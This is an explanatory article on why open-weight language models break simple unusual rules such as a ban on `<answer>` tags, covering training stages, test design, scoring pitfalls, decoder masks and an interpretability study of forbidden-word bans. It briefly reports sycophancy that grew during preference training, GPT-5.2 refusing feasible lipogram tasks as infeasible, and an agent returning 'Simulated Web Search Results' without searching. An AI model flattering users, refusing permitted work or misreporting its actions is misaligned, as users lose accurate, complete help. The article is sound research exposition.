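# Why open-weight language models fail to follow simple but unusual instructions, such as a ban on an output tag

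## How models are trained to follow instructions, and what makes an instruction unusual

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a request asks, including obeying any rules about the form of the answer. Chat models have become good at this, but they still break some short, clear rules. Suppose a user asks a model to add 17 and 25, then writes, "Do not put your answer inside `<answer>` tags." The model replies `<answer>42</answer>`. The sum is right, but the model broke a one-sentence rule that it could have followed by writing less.

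Researchers study such failures mostly in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The stray tag comes from how a program that predicts text is trained to answer requests.

### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Pretraining runs over a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

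$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really followed. A model with this training and no other is a base model. It continues text, and a request is just more text to continue. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, an online textbook chapter, a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may go on with "What is the capital of Germany?", where a tuned model would give the answer.

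Instruction tuning is further training that turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its openly documented model family, describes these stages twice, once for a version that reasons before it answers and once for a plain instruct version.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a good response. Training lowers the same loss as before, but the loss is computed only on the response tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the user's prompt.

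The next stage is preference training, in which each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The source of these pairs matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs for OLMo 3. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response. During this stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user regardless of the merits. Preference training can evidently teach behaviour that nobody intended.

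The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes its own answers, a program checks each one, and the check sets the reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second, trained model supplies the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the group:

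$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and 12 get 0, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

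Developers vary the order of these stages. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked examples, and then built R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with rounds of training on examples. Researchers disagree about how much these stages teach the model and how much they only bring out abilities the base model already has. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that base models can start following requests after surprisingly limited training.

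### Templates, tags and habitual formats

Instruction tuning presents conversations to the model in a fixed layout, the chat template. The template gives each message a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. It also marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure. Software adds these tokens to what the user types and ends the prompt with the token that opens the assistant's turn, so that a reply is the most likely continuation. When the reply is complete, the model produces the closing token and the software stops generating text.

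Much of the assistant's behaviour depends on these markers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites comparisons of base and tuned models which suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the template's tokens. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a signal in the template controls whether the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, with no change to the weights.

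A tag such as `<answer>` looks like a special token but is usually ordinary text, made of the same tokens the model uses for everything else. A model must produce its end-of-turn marker to finish its turn, but it can omit an `<answer>` tag without causing a problem unless a program searches the output for that tag.

Training programs check for the tag, which is one way it becomes a habit. In its prompt template, DeepSeek instructed R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and the reward gave equal weight to format and accuracy. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a stricter reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. An answer earned the reward only if it was numerically correct and stood inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. A correct answer without the wrapper therefore received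 the same reward as a wrong one, and its advantage was negative in any group that also contained wrapped correct answers.

A long run of this training raised the share of outputs with a valid wrapper from 10.8% to 98.3%, while the share of correct answers in any format rose only from 30.0% to 40.8%. The format also changed early in training. On one school problem, the model reached the answer 7 with essentially the same arithmetic before and after training, but the trained version added `<answer>7</answer>` at the end. In another, heavily trained run, outputs on the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than the tag with the answer in it. Training gave outputs without the tag a score of zero, so a user who bans the tag is asking such a model for the kind of output it was trained to avoid.

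Training can make a model favour one format even when the format itself isn't rewarded. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable style of solution, and then rewarded only correct answers. The outputs converged on the style of a single dataset, often within the first pass over the training problems. One model started with 62% of its solutions in one style and 28% in another, and ended up writing mostly in the second. The style that took over was usually the more accurate one, but not in every run. These models had at most a billion parameters and trained largely on mathematics, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how strong it is in a general chat model.

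### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is a rule about the form or wording of the answer, added to the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Only answer with yes or no." A negative constraint forbids something. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, opens with a request to name the capital of France without using the word Paris. A constraint is verifiable if a short program can check whether an output satisfies it, which is possible for "use no commas" but not for "be tactful." A tag ban is among the easiest constraints to verify.

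Models follow most bans. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain obvious related words. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google with 4 billion parameters, kept to the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, and in 91.2% when it did. The first figure is low because the base rate, which is how often a model produces the forbidden item when nothing forbids it, is high. One line of instruction removed most of the violations. A general inability to follow prohibitions is therefore a poor explanation for the bans that fail, and the particular rule is worth examining.

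### Four senses of "unusual"

A rule can be unusual because it is rare in training. Pyatkin and colleagues came close to isolating this effect by varying only the numbers in the rules. They trained models with RLVR on a set of rule templates, with values drawn from a range that the test did not use. For "at most N sentences", for instance, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. These models scored consistently lower than models trained on the tested range or on a wider range that included it. A rule that differs from those in the training data is literally out-of-distribution. For most models, outsiders can only infer whether a rule is out-of-distribution, because the developers keep the data private.

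A rule can also conflict with a trained habit. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models multiple-choice questions and asked for an incorrect option. On reading-comprehension questions that it could answer under the normal instruction, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct option 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Picking at random would have given an incorrect option about three-quarters of the time, far more often than the small model did.

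Models sometimes fail to follow an instruction because it conflicts with another one. The RLHF Book's sample system message describes a chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. If the user then asks for plain English, the model cannot obey both, and ignoring the user may be what the developer wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a milder conflict within a single message, which asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice. Many models prioritise the recipe over the rule, while models trained with RLVR on constraints tend to do the opposite.

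Some rules are hard to follow but not unusual. A lipogram, a text that avoids a given letter, is an old idea and easy to state, but a model that handles words as whole tokens has no direct access to their spelling. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 failed lipograms from 15 models. Of the 628 failures by DeepSeek V4 Pro, 566 were genuine attempts whose content contained the forbidden letter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it declared the task infeasible and used the forbidden letter in its explanation.

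A rule can be unusual in more than one of these senses, and the rest of the prompt can change which ones apply. For the model that Du and colleagues trained, a ban on `<answer>` tags goes against habit. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero includes an instruction to use those tags, so there the same ban also conflicts with another instruction. The ban is not hard in either setting. Someone who sees only the user's message and the reply cannot tell which setting was tested.

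### Not understanding, not being able, not applying

A model may break a rule because it does not understand the rule, cannot produce text that satisfies it, or understands and could satisfy it but does not apply it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (its expression on a given occasion). A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her, so one failed test does not prove that an ability is absent.

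Farajidizaji and Raina deal with ability by counting only the questions that a model can answer. Their instruction-following failure rate is

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer under the non-standard one. In the multiple-choice task a model that can find the right letter has three others with which to comply, so inability is hardly an excuse. The measure is looser in their arithmetic task, where the model had to return twice the correct answer: only the original number counts as a failure, and a botched doubling does not. Nor can it settle whether the smallest model misread the word "incorrect" or registered it and answered from habit anyway.

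Reasoning traces offer some evidence on that point. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with verifiable constraints, and used a separate ranking model to score how closely each trace dealt with the rule. For rules that need planning, such as rules that involve counting across the whole answer, the score had almost no correlation with success ($r \approx 0.02$). The average score was highest in cases where the model failed with reasoning on but passed with it off. Senthil Kumar interprets this as an execution gap, in which the model considers the rule in its trace but doesn't follow it in its answer. The evidence is indirect because the ranking model was trained to judge search results, and because the model can discuss a rule in its trace and still get it wrong.

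Laubrock used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones, with and without a negation. The probes did this almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still didn't use that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. So a network can represent how a "not" changes a sentence without its answer reflecting the change. Judging a statement is a different task from obeying a ban, so the result applies to bans only by analogy.

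### Why researchers use open weights

Probes need the network's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not expose. Researchers who have the weights can also change those states. Du and colleagues took the version of their model from before reinforcement learning and added to its activations the directions that the training had strengthened. The share of outputs with valid wrappers rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, close to the 53.3% that the model reached after a short training run. Random directions did not reproduce the effect. The experiment provided causal evidence about a tag habit, which researchers could not have obtained from outputs alone.

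Open-weight reasoning models are also more practical to study. They print their traces in full, while closed services often show only a summary, and a downloaded file stays the same, so anyone can repeat a test later. Their training data is not always public, however. Zhao and colleagues trained their own models partly because Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining.

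Much of the research uses open models, but closed models also fail to follow unusual instructions. In 2025, the closed models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the new constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote. The failed lipograms (texts meant to avoid a particular letter) of 2026 included 146 from Claude 4.7 Opus and 58 from GPT-5.5.

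## A forbidden tag: how to build and score the test

A seemingly easy way to test a ban on `<answer>` tags is to add the ban to some prompts and search the outputs for the tag. No published experiment seems to have forbidden a tag outright and counted how often it still appears, though a few come close.

The closest match to this test is a side experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). The researchers told six open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, which subjects' answers to put in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that many models use much like an answer tag. All six boxed more answers in the subjects where the instruction asked for boxes. Instructions against boxing worked less consistently, and some models still boxed math answers when the instruction said "not math". However, the researchers wrote these instructions into the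 start of the model's own reply, so the result may not carry over to a rule in a user's message.

*PACIFIC* (2025), a benchmark for instruction following in code, partially bans a tag. Its prompt requires the model to put each answer inside numbered `[ANSWER]` tags and use them nowhere else, which helps a program find the answers.

*System Prompt Overrides* (2025) tested a required tag. A system message told 36 models to wrap the answer in `[SAFE]` tags, and only a quarter did. But the user's message told the model to answer plainly and drop the tags, so a model that "failed" had followed the user's ban. The test therefore measures whether a model follows the system message or the user's message when the two conflict. It is also small, with ten prompts per model, and scores vary between runs. Claude Opus 4 passed four of the ten at the default temperature (the setting for randomness in choosing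 tokens) and seven at 0.7.

### Four arms

A better test needs a tag that the model prints by habit, and the habit depends on the questions. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions unlike those in the training, 26.6% of the base models' readable answers came with a `\boxed{}`, against 58.3% after training. On two sets of mathematics problems, the figure was 96% to 97% for both base and trained models. If a test banned boxes on the multiple-choice questions, many outputs would count as obedient even though the model would not have used a box anyway.

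Suppose a model usually prints `<answer>` on a set of 200 questions and never prints `<verdict>`. The test runs all 200 questions in four versions, or arms, which differ only in one added sentence. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Arm | Added sentence | Outputs with `<answer>` | Outputs with `<verdict>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | none | 160 | 0 |
| Habitual tag banned | "Do not put your answer inside `<answer>` tags." | 60 | 0 |
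| Unused tag banned | "Do not put your answer inside `<verdict>` tags." | 158 | 4 |
| Different format | "Give your answer on a last line that begins with Result:" | 20 | 0 |

The first arm gives the base rate, $b = 160/200 = 80\%$. In the second arm the violation rate is $v = 60/200 = 30\%$, so the compliance rate is 70%. The reduction compares the two:

$$R = 1 - \frac{v}{b} = 1 - \frac{30}{80} = 62.5\%$$

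Compliance alone can rank models wrongly. Suppose a second model prints the tag in 20% of its outputs without a ban and 15% with one. Its compliance rate is 85%, well above the first model's 70%, but the ban removed only a quarter of its tags. *Semantic Gravity Wells* attributes failed word bans partly to the model's tendency to produce the forbidden word, which is another reason to report the base rate beside every result.

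The ban on `<verdict>` tests whether naming a tag can put it into the output. This is plausible because *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports that a ban sometimes raises the probability of the word it names. Four stray tags in 200 outputs, with none in the no-ban arm, would only hint at this effect, because all four would land in the ban arm about 6% of the time even if naming the tag had no effect. The model never wrote the tag without the ban ($b$ is zero), so the 98% compliance rate means very little and the reduction is undefined.

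The same arm also checks what caused the drop from 160 to 60. In this arm the model writes `<answer>` 158 times, so a sentence about tags in general has almost no effect, and the drop must come from the rule against this particular tag. If the count had fallen to 70, the model would seem to be reacting to any mention of tags.

The last arm asks the model to end with a different line and never mentions the old tag. Suppose 190 of the 200 outputs end with the requested line and 20 contain `<answer>`. Then at least 10 do both, perhaps by wrapping the new line in the old tags. A model that does well in this arm and badly under the ban can drop its usual format when given another, so its difficulty is with the prohibition.

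### What the string search finds

A search for the characters `<answer>` can't distinguish a violation from a mention of the tag. The model may use the tag as markup around its answer, which is the violation being tested. It may also write "I will not use `<answer>` tags" and then answer plainly, or refuse the task and name the tag in its explanation. The search also can't show whether a model that avoided the tag gave a wrong, empty or much thinner answer as a result. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that models followed most bans on punctuation and words more than 90% of the time, but that their answers lost content when they did.

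In the same illustration, suppose 44 of the 60 matches are markup, 13 are quotations followed by a plain answer, and 3 are refusals. Of the 140 outputs without the tag, 24 get a question wrong that the model got right in the no-ban arm. The rate of real violations is then 22%, a 72.5% reduction, which is a larger reduction than the string search gave. But only 129 outputs, or 64.5%, obey the ban without making the answer worse. Some of those 24 answers might have changed even without the ban, because a model that samples its tokens doesn't always give the same answer twice. A second run of the no-ban arm would show how many.

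Whether quoting the tag breaks the rule depends on the rule's wording. "Do not put your answer inside `<answer>` tags" allows quoting it, while "The characters `<answer>` must not appear in your response" forbids it. Test designers should settle the wording first, then choose a check that matches it.

The failed lipograms show how much the sorting can matter. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Mariya Vasileva used a strict rule that the letter must not appear anywhere, "No exceptions," so even an apology that names the letter fails. The table gives her full sorting for five of the 15 models. "Genuine" failures are real attempts that contain the letter in their content.

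| Model | All failures | Genuine | Refusal | Restated the rule | Upper/lower-case artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 3 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 has nearly as many total failures as Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama has ten times as many genuine violations. GPT-5.2's refusals still failed users, who asked for a text and got an explanation of why the model wouldn't write it, but training against a stubborn habit wouldn't fix refusals. A tag ban should produce fewer refusals than a lipogram, because leaving out a tag isn't hard.

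The sorting can also be wrong. Vasileva's first classifier found only 8 cases of a model restating the rule. When she checked the top-ranked "genuine" failures by hand, four of five were restatements, and a broader search pattern moved 106 more cases out of the "genuine" category. For a new test, it would be wise to read a sample from every category before trusting the counts.

### Between the model and the scorer

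The scorer often reads text that differs from what the model wrote, because several programs handle the output first. The test described so far doesn't account for this.

The chat template or the person running the test can write the first tokens of the reply. For its Taboo experiments, *Don't Say It!* switched off reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by starting the model's turn with a token that leads straight to the final answer. Some templates also start the reply with the marker that opens the reasoning trace, so that marker can appear in a transcript even though the model didn't generate it.

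Software can also remove tags from the output. Many libraries drop special tokens when they convert output into readable text, so a tag that the developer registered as a special token disappears. Serving programs also parse tool calls, which are the model's requests to run an outside program such as a web search. Qwen models write these requests between tags, and Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran their main server with a parser that turns the tagged text into a separate field of the response. A scorer that searched only the message text would miss the tags, so the researchers checked both the field and the text. A web page can also mislead a human reader, because a browser treats `<answer>` as an unknown HTML element and displays only its contents.

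The safest record is the sequence of token IDs the model generated, stored with the full templated prompt. The check for the forbidden tag should run on that record.

Checking whether the answer is right requires a separate, more lenient program. The evaluator in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) takes the last boxed answer, falls back on phrases such as "the final answer is", and strips off wrappers such as code fences. These steps help it judge the answer, but they would hide whether the model followed a format rule. If the program looks for the answer only inside the forbidden tag, it will mark every output that obeys the ban as wrong. The extractors examined in *Same Answer, New Box* similarly read only `\boxed{}`, so they missed most of the base models' answers to the multiple-choice questions.

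Truncation causes the opposite error. An output that reaches its length limit before the model states the answer contains no answer tag, so a careless scorer counts it as obedient. The limit can matter a great deal for models that reason at length. When Vasileva raised it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens for Claude 4.7 Opus, the model moved from tenth place to second.

Tags caused scoring errors in her benchmark too. She audited the checks in an earlier version and found 5,733 doubtful verdicts among 55,962 failures. In nearly two-thirds of the doubtful verdicts, the model's text had followed the rule, but an added note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'" broke it. She then told models to put the final text inside `<answer>` tags and scored only that text. But some models quoted that instruction before following it, and the program extracted text from the quoted tag instead of the real one. This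 affected at least 7,581 scored checks until Vasileva made the program use the last tag instead of the first.

DeepSeek V4 Pro used the answer tags in only 73% of its responses. For the rest, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning before the text. In half of DeepSeek's genuine lipogram failures, the forbidden letter first appears within the first 1% of the response. Vasileva takes early violations to mean that models either use the letter almost immediately or avoid it throughout. For DeepSeek, some of these violations may instead come from reasoning that was scored as part of the essay. Its 566 genuine failures are therefore probably an overcount, but the size of the error can't be determined without the raw outputs. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 is large enough that this error is unlikely to explain all of it.

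### One rule or many

Real prompts often contain a tag ban among other rules. Vasileva's main experiment shows why a test built that way would be hard to interpret. She wrote checks for 36 kinds of rule, such as an exact number of sentences, no digits, or a forbidden word, and combined between 1 and 12 of them in each of 4,527 prompts. A program removed combinations that no text could satisfy, except in a separate set of deliberately impossible prompts. The ranges for details such as the required word count were the same regardless of the number of rules.

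The average pass rate for a single rule falls slowly as the number of rules $k$ grows. It follows

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

which gives about 41% at eight rules. The share of outputs that satisfy every rule falls much faster, to 5.7% at eight. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, drops below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 do so at three or fewer.

Vasileva attributes the collapse to the accumulation of rules. Breaking one rule is only weakly correlated with breaking another in the same output (the average correlation between pairs of rules is 0.067), so the chance of following every rule is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. Multiplying the average pass rate gives too low a figure, though. If eight rules were independent and each was followed 41% of the time, about 0.08% of outputs would follow all eight, far below the observed 5.7%. Part of the gap comes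 from averaging over very unequal models. At eight rules, GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of individual checks and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12.1%. Pass rates also differ between rules, so the average doesn't describe any particular model or prompt.

Of the 36 rules, the forbidden word is the most relevant to tag bans. Models obeyed it 98% of the time when it stood alone and 87.4% of the time in prompts with eight or more rules, the smallest decline in the benchmark. Compliance fell much faster for rules that require counting or tracking through the whole text. A crowded prompt is therefore unlikely to explain why a model prints a banned tag most of the time. However, the 98% lacks a base rate. If the forbidden words were ones that models seldom use, most of the compliance would have happened without the rule.

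The impossible prompts are also evidence that prohibitions are not weak in general. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers written in digits, models followed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and never followed the requirement. When one rule banned a letter and another required a list of words containing it, they followed the ban in at most 7% of cases. Which rule models break seems to depend on what the rules are about, not only on whether one is a prohibition.

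### Banning the tag in the decoder

There is a way to get perfect compliance without instructing the model at all. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the software replaces a token's score with $-\infty$, the token's probability becomes zero and the model can't print it. Engineers call this a mask. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it works even if the prompt includes an instruction to print the forbidden token.

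Li and colleagues came across such a ban by accident. Their company ran an agent that was supposed to research a buyer with search tools and then report in JSON, a strict data format. The agent searched when it had only the tools, but stopped searching when the JSON requirement was also switched on. The researchers reproduced this with six open-weight models. All six called a tool in every run without the requirement and in no run with it, a 100% reduction by the measure used above. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model in the comparison, kept calling tools.

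The serving software caused the problem. It compiles the JSON requirement into a grammar and, at each step, masks every token the grammar doesn't permit. A Qwen tool call begins with `<`, which can't begin a JSON document. JSON does allow `<` inside a quoted string, but a tag there is only data and wouldn't start a search. Telling the model that tools were mandatory had no effect. Further training, including one run on 6,000 examples, didn't help either, because training can only change the scores the model gives to tokens, and the mask overrides those scores.

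The outputs clearly followed the required format, but the answers were poor. Some models returned valid JSON with empty fields. One filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others set a field named `need_search` to true but never ran a search. Letting the model use its tools first, then imposing the JSON format in a second pass, restored both the searches and the content of the answers.

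Most of this evidence comes from a single prompt about a lighting importer, repeated five times per condition, although one Qwen model gave the same result on more than 200 other queries. Li and colleagues traced the mask only in one serving program and for Qwen's tag format, so the explanation is an inference for the other model families. They also suggest that models may prioritize the format over the action. We can't use these runs to test this possibility, because the mask alone is enough to produce the zero.

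Masking forbidden words doesn't necessarily ruin the output. In the Taboo games of *Don't Say It!*, masking raised Gemma 3's compliance rate from 91.2% under the instruction to 98.5%. In a small study with eight participants, people guessed the word from 38.1% of the masked descriptions and 23.4% of those written under the instruction. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched on, compliance was higher with the instruction (97.4%) than with the mask (92.3%). The mask blocked the forbidden words, but the model sometimes printed the word it was supposed to describe.

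Masks also tend to block too much. One Taboo card forbade an Italian phrase containing the words for "for" and "the", and the mask built from it removed 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated. Masking a tag would cause the same problem, because `<answer>` usually consists of several ordinary tokens. Masking `<` would block HTML and the less-than sign, and masking "answer" would remove a useful word. The second method in *Don't Say It!* avoids most of this. The model writes freely until it completes a forbidden word. The software then returns to where the word began, blocks its first token at that position only, and lets the model continue. The same procedure could block the complete string `<answer>`.

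Blocking the tag outright doesn't measure instruction following, because the model can't disobey. It would still be useful as a fifth arm. If a model answers as accurately with the tag blocked as with no ban, it can do the task without the tag, so inability doesn't explain why it prints the tag when a user asks it not to.

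## A forbidden word: what happens inside the model

A written ban, unlike a mask, has to work through the model's own scores. Given the instruction "do not use the word Paris", the model must assign *Paris* a lower probability than it otherwise would. Researchers can measure that drop, and with open weights they can see where in the network it happens.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the independent researcher Shailesh Rana did this for one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Errors in the first version affected several conclusions, so Rana reran every experiment and published a corrected version.

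### Semantic pressure

Rana collected 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word. Some are idioms with the last word missing ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___"). Some are based on facts from the database Wikidata, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a language model wrote the rest. Rana asked Qwen for a one-word answer to each prompt, both with and without a ban on the expected word. For each prompt with the ban, Rana randomly sampled 16 answers, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

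The paper's main variable is semantic pressure, $P_0$, the probability that the model answers with the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. It is the base rate for a single prompt. A word can be written in several ways, so the definition adds them up:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} P(s \mid c)\, P(\text{word ends} \mid c, s)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt without the ban, and $S(X)$ contains the variants of the word $X$, with and without capitals or a leading space. $P(s \mid c)$ is the product of the probabilities of the variant's tokens. The last factor is the probability that the next token doesn't begin with a letter or digit, so "Paris." counts and "Parisian" doesn't. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.85 and "paris" 0.01, and the word always ends there, $P_0$ is 0.86.

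Violations become more common as pressure rises. The fitted curve is

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The predicted violation rate rises from about 6% at $P_0 = 0.1$, where the bracketed term is −2.67, to about 39% at $P_0 = 0.9$, where it is −0.47. The table compares the predicted curve with the observed rates.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
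|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

About three-quarters of the prompts are in the lowest and highest ranges, so the shape of the curve in between is less certain. The curve summarizes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it, so you can't use it to predict whether the model will obey a particular ban.

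The ban clearly has an effect. In the highest range, the model would give the forbidden word about 90% of the time without a ban, and it does so 43.9% of the time with one. That is still a lot of violations for such a short rule. One reason may be that the rule often leaves no right answer. If a model must name the capital of France in one word without writing "Paris", it has to break the rule or get the question wrong. Some of the violations may therefore occur because the model prioritizes the question over the rule, much as the recipe took priority over the rule in the case Pyatkin and colleagues described.

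### Following the word through the layers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}$$

The attention output $a^{(\ell)}$ brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward network computes its output $f^{(\ell)}$ only from what is already at the current position. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every token. The ban comes earlier in the prompt, so it can influence the answer only if attention carries information about it to the position where the model produces its first word.

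The logit lens applies that last step early. It takes the stream after layer $\ell$ and computes

$$P^{(\ell)}(X) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)_X,$$

the probability that the word would get if the network stopped there. Rana compared bans that failed with bans that worked. A ban counted as a failure if the model's answer contained the word when it always chose the most probable token, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The forbidden word's probability emerges only in the late layers, and that is also where the failures diverge from the successes. The lens may miss information that earlier layers hold in another form, because the model never has to produce a token from those layers.

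The second method splits the word's final logit into parts. If the final rescaling is treated as fixed, the logit is a plain sum, with one term for each attention output and one for each feed-forward output. Among the high-pressure prompts (those with $P_0$ of at least 0.8), the last layer contributed the following under the ban:

| Contribution to the forbidden word's logit, layer 27 | Bans that worked (465) | Bans that failed (438) |
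|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The feed-forward networks push towards the word in all the late layers, whether or not the word is banned. Under the ban, attention in layers 25 to 27 pushes against the word. Without the ban, the contributions are nearly identical for the two groups of prompts, so the differences in the table come from how the model handled the rule.

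The feed-forward difference, about 2.8 logits, is the larger one. It would multiply the word's odds against a rival word by about 16 if the rival's score stayed the same, but the method measures only the forbidden word's score, and the same layer may have raised its rivals too. Attention probably matters more than its own smaller difference suggests, because a feed-forward network works on what earlier layers have left at its position. Its weaker push in the successful cases probably depends on information about the ban that attention had already brought there.

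Attribution shows where a score comes from, but not whether changing a layer would change the answer. Rana tested that with activation patching, running 250 prompts, half of them failures, with and without the ban. Rana then reran each prompt with the ban, replacing the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the stream recorded without the ban. The table shows how much this changed the forbidden word's probability.

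| Layer replaced | Bans that worked | Bans that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Replacing the stream at an early layer with the one from the run without the ban has no effect, because later layers can still read the ban from the prompt. In the successful cases, the replacement has almost no effect up to layer 25, which suggests that much of the suppression enters in the last two layers. In the failures, it makes the forbidden word *less* likely, so the ban had increased the word's presence in the stream. This is already visible in layers 20 to 23.

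Two details weaken the result. First, the stream after layer 27 fully determines the next token, so replacing it must reproduce the probability without the ban. The +0.38 is just the average amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability, and it gives no further evidence about the mechanism. Second, the sample contains equal numbers of prompts from each pressure range, although 70% of all failures come from the highest range. It therefore over-represents low-pressure failures, in which the ban usually raised the word's probability, and the average over all 624 failures could be quite different.

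Replacing the attention output of one layer at a time changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounts for the effect.

### Priming and override

Rana sorts the failures by comparing $P_0$ with $P_1$, the word's probability under the ban. In priming failures (27.2%), the ban raised the probability ($P_1 > P_0$), as if naming the word had worked as a cue. In override failures (39.9%), the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still answered with the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the ban made little difference to the probability.

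The ban also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of the successes. In total, it did so for about 410 prompts, and the model broke the rule in 41% of them, compared with 22% of the other 2,090. A rise is therefore a risk factor, but the model still complied in most of the cases where one occurred.

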